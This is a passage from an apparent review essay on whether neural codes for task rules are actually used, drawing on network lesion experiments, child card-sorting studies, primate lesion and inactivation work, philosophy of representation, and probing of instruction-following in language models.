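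In the study's nearly triangular form of the recurrent weights, the diagonal blocks describe activity patterns that persist, fade or oscillate on their own, and the entries above the diagonal are one-way couplings between these patterns. Dräger sorted the patterns by how slowly they fade, called the slowest ones the leading group, and deleted couplings within and between the groups. He left the input and output weights unchanged. Refitting the output weights would have tested only whether the information was still somewhere in the network, not whether the original network could use it.

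In a copying task, the network received eight symbols, each made up of eight values that were $+1$ or $-1$, and then had to keep replaying them with no further input. One network of 72 units replayed 128 symbols perfectly. Deleting the couplings among the faster-fading patterns left its accuracy at 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting the couplings from those patterns to the leading group reduced accuracy to about 64%, and deleting the couplings within the leading group reduced it to 88%.

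This network could lose the couplings among its faster-fading patterns, but couplings of this type were essential in other cases. The damaging deletion in the context-dependent task removed them. In a sine-wave generation task, deleting them raised the error by 2.08, which made the output much worse than a constant guess. Whether a connection matters therefore depends on the task and on the solution the network has learned.

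Deleting couplings may leave a network's performance unchanged for more than one reason. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* notes that simple tasks may occupy only a few directions of activity, so the deleted couplings might connect patterns that were hardly active. The study also did not test what information the couplings carried. For a rule task, a researcher could fit a new probe for the rule after each deletion. If the probe could no longer decode the rule from some units but the network's responses stayed the same, the network evidently did not need the rule information in those units. This method would leave the units' other signals largely intact, whereas silencing the units would remove them.

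### A rule that is connected but too weak to win

A rule may also fail to affect behaviour because something stronger opposes it. The best-known possible case comes from the Dimensional Change Card Sort, in which a young child sorts picture cards by one feature, such as colour, and then has to switch to another, such as shape. Most three-year-olds keep sorting by the first feature, whichever it was, even when the experimenter reminds them of the new rule before each card.

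The same children often seem to know the new rule. In the example that Blackwell (2009) takes from Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996), one pile is marked with a red truck and the other with a blue flower. If the experimenter asks which pile is for trucks in the shape game, the children pick the right one, marked with the red truck. Yet they go on to sort a card showing a blue truck into the flower pile, because the colours match. Six-year-olds make a similar error when they have to switch from judging a speaker's mood by words to judging it by tone of voice.

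Morton and Munakata (2002), in *Active versus latent representations*, used neural network models to explain this as a competition between two kinds of memory. Active memory, which they associate with the prefrontal cortex, holds the current rule. Latent memory, which they associate with the posterior cortex, is a bias built up by experience. *Prefrontal cortex and dynamic categorization tasks* describes a related model in which a prefrontal system maintains the rule as ongoing activity and a second system stores associations between stimuli and responses in its connection weights. The prefrontal activity favours the relevant features in the second system, which is especially important when a new rule has to overcome a well-learned association. The model also reproduced a double dissociation between lesions of two frontal areas.

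This example, whose numbers are not from either model, illustrates how the competition can produce the children's behaviour. Suppose the active shape rule supports the truck pile with strength 0.4, and the habit of sorting by colour supports the blue pile with strength 0.6 whenever the child sees a blue card.

| Situation | Support for the truck pile | Support for the blue pile | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
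| Sorting a blue truck | 0.4 | 0.6 | Blue pile (wrong) |
| "Where do the trucks go?" | 0.4 | 0 | Truck pile (right) |
| Sorting a blue truck, with stronger active memory | 0.7 | 0.6 | Truck pile (right) |
| Sorting a blue truck, with a weaker colour habit | 0.4 | 0.3 | Truck pile (right) |

The question mentions no colour, so the old habit does not interfere and a weak memory of the rule is enough to answer it. Morton and Munakata suggest that apparent gaps between knowledge and action may arise because answering the question involves less conflict than acting on the rule. Their models also explain why children master formally similar tasks at different ages, because the initial bias may be stronger in one task than in another. Morton and Munakata attribute the improvement with age to the development of the prefrontal cortex.

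Here the rule is connected to the response but does not change the choice. Deleting the active rule would reduce support for the truck pile from 0.4 to 0, and the child would still choose the blue pile. A researcher who lesioned the rule and measured only sorting would therefore classify it as unused. Raising the rule signal to more than 1.5 times its strength would change the choice, whereas strengthening a signal along an unobservable direction would not, however large the increase. This mechanism also leads to errors, so it does not by itself explain the 2022 agent, which performed well after losing its rule-selective units.

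One objection is that the children may not know the new rule. *When seeing is knowing* (2012) reports that children who failed to switch relied on the visible target cards to answer the questions, and guessed when the cards were out of view. If the question mentions trucks and one of the piles shows a truck, a child can point to it without remembering any rule. The usual questions may therefore overestimate what the children know, just as an overly flexible probe may overestimate what a network encodes, and there may be no dissociation to explain.

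Others accept the dissociation but dispute that the rule is merely weak. In *The development of executive function in early childhood*, Zelazo, Muller and colleagues (2003) attribute development to the complexity of the rules that children can formulate and use. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sticking to the Rules* explains this idea: three-year-olds may have a rule for each game but no higher rule that determines which one applies. In a network, this would be like storing two sets of responses without a gate to choose between them. Strengthening one set might change the choice, but it would not enable the network to switch back and forth.

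Buss and Spencer (2014) propose a different network model in which attention to a dimension, such as colour or shape, changes the activity of groups of units tuned to its features. The model develops as its connections strengthen. Buss also reports that the frontal cortex is weakly active in children who fail to switch and strongly active in those who succeed. We would expect this if weak active memory causes the errors, but the finding is a correlation, and a child who lacks a higher-order rule might also show less frontal activity.

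Explaining a child's failure by a weak rule becomes circular if the failure is the only evidence that the rule is weak. It would help to test Morton and Munakata's prediction that children should also fail questions that involve the conflict, such as where a particular blue truck goes in the shape game. In an artificial network, a researcher can avoid the circularity entirely by measuring how much the rule and the habit each contribute to the response before the choice, and then calculating how much stronger the rule would have to be to override the habit.

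## What an unused rule implies for claims about representation

Neuroscientists often combine evidence that some neurons in a brain region encode a rule with evidence that damage to the region makes an animal worse at following it. These findings don't establish that those neurons guide the behaviour, and AlKhamissi and colleagues used their 2022 result to challenge that inference. Removing the rule-selective units from their agent's recurrent network did little harm, but removing certain other units did much more. A lesion of the whole network would have removed both kinds, and the damage would have looked like evidence that the rule-selective units mattered.

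Two imaginary regions, C and D, show where the inference fails. Both contain rule-selective units and other units, but the response depends only on the other units in region C and only on the rule-selective units in region D. The table gives accuracy on the balanced match/non-match task.

| | Other units intact | Other units silenced |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule-selective units intact** | C: 95%, D: 95% | C: 50%, D: 95% |
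| **Rule-selective units silenced** | C: 95%, D: 50% | C: 50%, D: 50% |

Lesioning a whole region lets us compare only the top left cell with the bottom right one, and the regions are identical in those two cells. To tell the regions apart, we need to fill in the remaining cells, which requires a lesion that removes one kind of unit and spares the other. The other units in region C might carry something else that the task requires, such as the first picture, rather than the rule.

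### Frontal lesions and a rule that monkeys must infer

Researchers still make this inference, but more carefully. In *Dissociating Frontal Lobe Lesion Induced Deficits in Rule Value Learning*, Capkova, Ainsworth and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from 18 macaques that performed a version of the Wisconsin card-sorting task before and after surgery. Like the networks that Liu and Wang trained, the monkeys had to infer whether to match by colour or by shape. The rule changed once a monkey was right on 85% of 20 consecutive trials. Each session lasted 300 trials, so the number of rule blocks a monkey completed measures how well it did the task.

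Surgeons had removed one of five frontal areas from each monkey. The researchers fitted a learning model to the choices, in which each rule has a value $v$ that changes after the monkey applies it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,(r - v).$$

Here $r$ is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and the learning rate $\alpha$ may differ between rewarded and unrewarded trials. Another parameter measures how randomly the monkey chooses, given the two values.

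| Area removed | Rule blocks per session | Chance of repeating a choice after an expected reward | Randomness of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 13.07 → 6.00 | 0.88 → 0.70 | 0.36 → 0.46 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 11.35 → 7.38 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.45 |
| Principal sulcus | 11.40 → 8.65 | 0.83 → 0.77 | 0.36 → 0.43 |
| Superior dorsolateral cortex | 13.01 → 13.3 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.31 → 0.33 |
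| Frontopolar cortex | 13.82 → 14.03 | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.33 → 0.31 |

Orbitofrontal lesions lowered the learning rate after a reward from 0.75 to 0.37. A single reward would then raise a rule's value from 0.5 to about 0.69, compared with about 0.88 before surgery. Lesions of the principal sulcus, a groove in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, didn't significantly change either learning rate. Monkeys with these lesions seemed to learn which rule was rewarded but then fail to stick to it.

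Capkova and colleagues connect this deficit with earlier recordings, in which dorsolateral prefrontal neurons encoded the current rule regardless of the picture. They argue that the findings together support the idea that the sulcus is needed to keep the rule in working memory.

Their case is much stronger than the bare inference. None of the lesions impaired matching by colour or shape when the rule stayed the same, so the monkeys could still see the pictures and compare them. About 91% of errors after a rule change, both before and after surgery, came from applying the wrong rule. The monkeys rarely chose the picture that matched in neither feature, whereas a general loss of ability would have made that choice more common. An earlier study also found that monkeys with sulcus lesions did especially badly when the interval between trials grew longer, as expected from a memory deficit.

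But to decide whether to keep a rule, a monkey has to remember both the rule it applied and whether a reward followed. Losing neurons that stored the reward could produce much the same deficit, so the rule neurons beside them might be unused. The model also doesn't exclude the vaguer explanation that sulcus lesions made choices more random, which would also make a monkey abandon a well-established rule more often. Randomness increased almost as much after sulcus lesions as after cingulate lesions (0.07 against 0.08), although only the cingulate change was significant (p = 0.022, against 0.052).

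The recordings are also difficult to match to the lesion. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex includes both the principal sulcus, which is necessary for the task, and the superior area, which monkeys lost without any effect on the task. Saying only that dorsolateral neurons encode the rule therefore leaves unclear whether those neurons are in the necessary part. If the superior area contains rule-selective neurons, they would be candidates for an encoding that the task doesn't require.

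A direct test of whether the brain uses an encoded rule would be to silence the neurons that encode it, spare their neighbours, and then do the reverse. Fewer than half of the prefrontal neurons that Wallis and colleagues recorded were rule-selective, so removing such a region also removes many other neurons. Surgery can also cut fibres that pass through the region. Drugs avoid the fibres but still select neurons by location. The experiment needs a way to select neurons by what they encode. Even then, if silencing them did not impair performance, redundancy could be the reason, as it could in artificial networks.

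### Parietal neurons that predict choices

A weaker fix is to compare regions whose activity predicts behaviour to different degrees. If encoding were a good guide to use, silencing the region that predicts behaviour best should impair behaviour the most. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) found the opposite.

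The monkeys judged the direction of a moving pattern and reported it by looking at one of two targets. The researchers studied the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). LIP activity ramps up or down during the trial, faster when the motion is stronger, as though it were adding up the evidence. The researchers measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the choice across trials with an identical stimulus, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

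They then injected muscimol, which silences cell bodies but not passing fibres, and checked with electrodes that the neurons had gone quiet. The silenced volume had a radius of about 2.5 millimetres.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction of the choice | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

The MT result makes sense if the choice depends on thousands of neurons that each supply a little of the evidence, because any one of them would then correlate only weakly with the choice. The LIP result is harder to reconcile with the idea that LIP computes the decision. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's signals may be feedback from elsewhere or a by-product of extensive training.

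The experiments had also ruled out several easy explanations. In a separate task where the monkeys could look at either target for a reward, silencing LIP made them choose the target on the opposite side less often, so the drug was working. Performance didn't change over the session in a way that suggested recovery. The other hemisphere wasn't obviously compensating for the silenced one either, since placing both targets on the affected side made no clear difference.

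LIP strongly encodes the choice, yet confirmed silencing of LIP had almost no effect on the decision. This is the closest finding in animals to the 2022 result, although a choice is not a rule and LIP's signals are closer to the response than a rule would be.

### Replies: too little silenced, too late, in the wrong place

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP, in one hemisphere of four monkeys. In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys avoided the target on the side opposite the silenced area. In the pooled sessions with a clear bias, the monkeys were initially right on only about 60% of trials where that target was correct, compared with 80–100% where the other one was. The bias then faded and had nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons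 were still silent. With muscimol, the bias also weakened from one session to the next.

An average over a long session could easily hide such an effect. If a bias of 20 percentage points shrank steadily to zero over 400 trials, its average over 1,000 trials would be only 4 points. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a brain area can have a causal role even if inactivating it does not impair performance, because other areas may learn to take over its function.

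The reply doesn't fully answer Katz and colleagues, who looked for recovery within sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left many relevant neurons active, which would make the initial deficit weaker and the recovery quicker, but this plausible explanation is untested. It is also unclear what the silenced neurons had been contributing. Silencing LIP mainly shifted the monkeys' choices to one side and had inconsistent effects on their sensitivity to the evidence. Katz and colleagues saw a similar shift in their free-choice task, where there was no evidence to weigh, so the bias may reflect LIP's role in attending to one side of space. But two monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment, after the bias in their decisions had faded. Simple neglect of one side would have affected both their decisions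 and their choice of treats.

Zhou and Freedman raise a different objection, that earlier work had tested the wrong part of the task. Katz and colleagues had placed a target in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered, and they acknowledged that nobody had tried placing the moving pattern there. Zhou and Freedman compared the two arrangements and found that silencing the posterior parietal cortex, the larger region that contains LIP, impaired decisions more when the moving pattern was in the affected field than when a target was. A lesion study that tests only one arrangement can therefore miss a use that shows up in the other.

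The effect of inactivating a brain region can also depend on training. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, described by Medical Xpress (2019), mice needed their posterior parietal cortex to judge newly presented tones, but not after two more days of training on the same tones. Ranadive and colleagues found that class-selective units in image networks also become less important with training. Monkeys in decision experiments are usually very well trained, so an inactivation that doesn't impair them may be better evidence about practised decisions than about new ones.

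The objection about practice also applies to the 2022 agent, but the main objection, compensation by learning, mostly doesn't. A network with frozen weights can't relearn the task after a lesion, so it can compensate only with what is already there: backup units, a cue that is still on, or a memory that returns the rule.

If compensation is a concern, researchers can ask where a signal comes from before they ask what it does. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns that correlations between neurons and choices may come from top-down signals, which reach the neurons from areas nearer the decision. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes a way to test whether a choice signal arises locally. The researchers measured how well local electrical activity predicted choices in four macaques, before and after silencing the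 local neurons' spikes. A choice signal that survives the silencing must come from elsewhere. In an artificial network, the equivalent would be to cut a unit's incoming connections one group at a time and see when the unit stops encoding the rule.

### Is an unused code a representation?

AlKhamissi and colleagues called their agent's rule code an "epiphenomenal representation", which is a contradiction in terms on one influential view in philosophy. Shea holds that many explanations in cognitive science rest on internal entities that stand in an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and interact in internal processes, where both the relation and the processes serve some task or function. A rule-selective unit whose activity nothing else in the network uses would correlate with the rule, but it would not interact in such processes or serve a task or function.

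Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this family of views into criteria that a researcher can test. She divides a model at some intermediate point. The earlier part turns the input into a vector of activity, and the later part turns that vector into an output. The activity represents a property if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** it carries information about the property.
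- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly for some input.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and leaves the details to rival theories. She includes the third because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. Suppose a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation might be that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires an internal state that can stand for "verb" even when the word is a noun, and that can lead the rest of the model to treat the word as a verb.

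An unused rule code meets the first condition but fails the second and third. It fails the third because, for Harding, a state is incorrect when it leads later processing to treat the input as having a property it lacks, and setting an idle rule unit to "match" on a non-match trial has no effect on later processing. The replacement experiments therefore test the second and third conditions together. If the network follows the rule the researcher copied in, it uses the code, and the code was wrong about the trial.

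*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts much of this approach but makes two objections. First, Harding's verdicts hold only relative to a task, which makes them less general and so, it argues, less explanatory. Second, it objects to the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation needn't include the possibility of error.

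The first objection has some force for rule codes. In the networks of Masse and colleagues, synapses kept traces of old stimuli that seemed harmless only because the task never repeated a non-matching stimulus. Whether such a trace is a representation would then depend on which trials the experimenter happened to include. But counting a trace as a representation if it would affect behaviour on some task is also awkward, because almost any trace would qualify. It seems better to judge whether a trace is a representation relative to a particular task, and to name that task. Harding, citing the philosopher Rosa Cao, notes that this is easier for artificial systems than for animals because training optimises an explicit objective.

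Redundancy is a harder case for the use view. Harding ties representation to counterfactuals such as "if the system hadn't represented this property, it would have failed". In the earlier network A, either of two units suffices for the rule, so that counterfactual is true of the pair but false of each unit. Yet each unit contributes to every decision, and giving one of them a large enough wrong value reverses the response, so it seems strange to say that only the pair represents the rule and that a single unit represents nothing. The use view handles this case well only if it defines use by the effect of replacing a unit's value rather than deleting the unit.

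The rival view is that a state represents something if it carries information about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the long tradition behind this view, in which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. The view explains why probes seem relevant to representation, and it fits the usage of machine-learning researchers, who often call any internal state of a network a "representation". An old problem for the view is explaining how a representation can be wrong. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which leaves no room for misrepresentation. Other accounts of information avoid this problem.

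A more practical argument for counting decodable information as representation is that an observer can use it even if the network doesn't. Someone monitoring a network may care only whether the current rule can be decoded from its states. An unused code can also become important later if further training connects it to the output or a new task requires it.

The trouble is that information is too easy to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) defines probing as estimating the mutual information between a network's states and a property, and shows that under a mild assumption a language model's states contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. The same reasoning applies to a cued rule. If $u$ is the input, $h$ is the hidden state and nothing else tells the network the rule, then

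$$I(R; h) \le I(R; u),$$

because processing can lose information about the rule but can't create any. The two sides are equal whenever an observer could recover the cue from the hidden state. An untrained random network would usually qualify, and so would the cue light itself. On a pure information view, the light on the screen represents the rule as well as any trained network does.

A defender of the information view could reply that information counts as representation only if it is in a convenient form, such as one that a linear probe can read and that generalises to new pictures. That excludes some cases, but an untrained network may still pass, so the information view can't support the explanations for which scientists usually want the concept. Saying that a network got a trial wrong because it represented the rule as "match" implies that the network used that representation. When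 nobody has yet shown that a code is used, the right description is the weaker one, that the hidden state encodes the rule.

### Probes for instructions in language models

The same distinction applies to large language models, most of which are transformers rather than recurrent networks. *Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes "reading", which locates concepts such as truthfulness, or functions such as lying, in a model's internal states, from "control", which uses those findings to change the model's behaviour. Locating a concept or function doesn't guarantee that it can be used for control.

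Suppose a researcher gives a model 500 prompts that include the instruction to answer in French, and it follows the instruction on 400 of them. A probe could detect the instruction on all 500, because the words are in the prompt and the model's states depend on them. Detecting the instruction therefore wouldn't distinguish the 100 answers that failed to follow it from the rest. To learn whether a decoded instruction predicts obedience, the researcher has to hold the instruction fixed and compare the states before obedient and disobedient answers. A difference between those states would be a correlation and wouldn't establish that they caused the model to obey.

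Drawing conclusions from a lesion that has no effect is just as risky. If the researcher erases the instruction from one layer's state at the last word, a later layer can retrieve it from the words of the instruction, much as a recurrent network recovers a rule from a cue that stays on. One of Harding's examples is the activity at a single layer and position in the text. If an intervention there has no effect, the result applies only to that layer and position. Redundant units can also make a lesion look harmless, as Oskin found in his language model.

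A stricter experiment would use two prompts that differ only in the instruction, "answer in French" and "answer in German", and copy the decoded part of the state from one to the other at every layer and position where a probe can decode it. If the answers switch language, that part of the state can determine which instruction the model follows. If they don't, the researcher can copy the complete states at the same places. If that switches the language, the model was getting the instruction from something in those states that the probe didn't decode.
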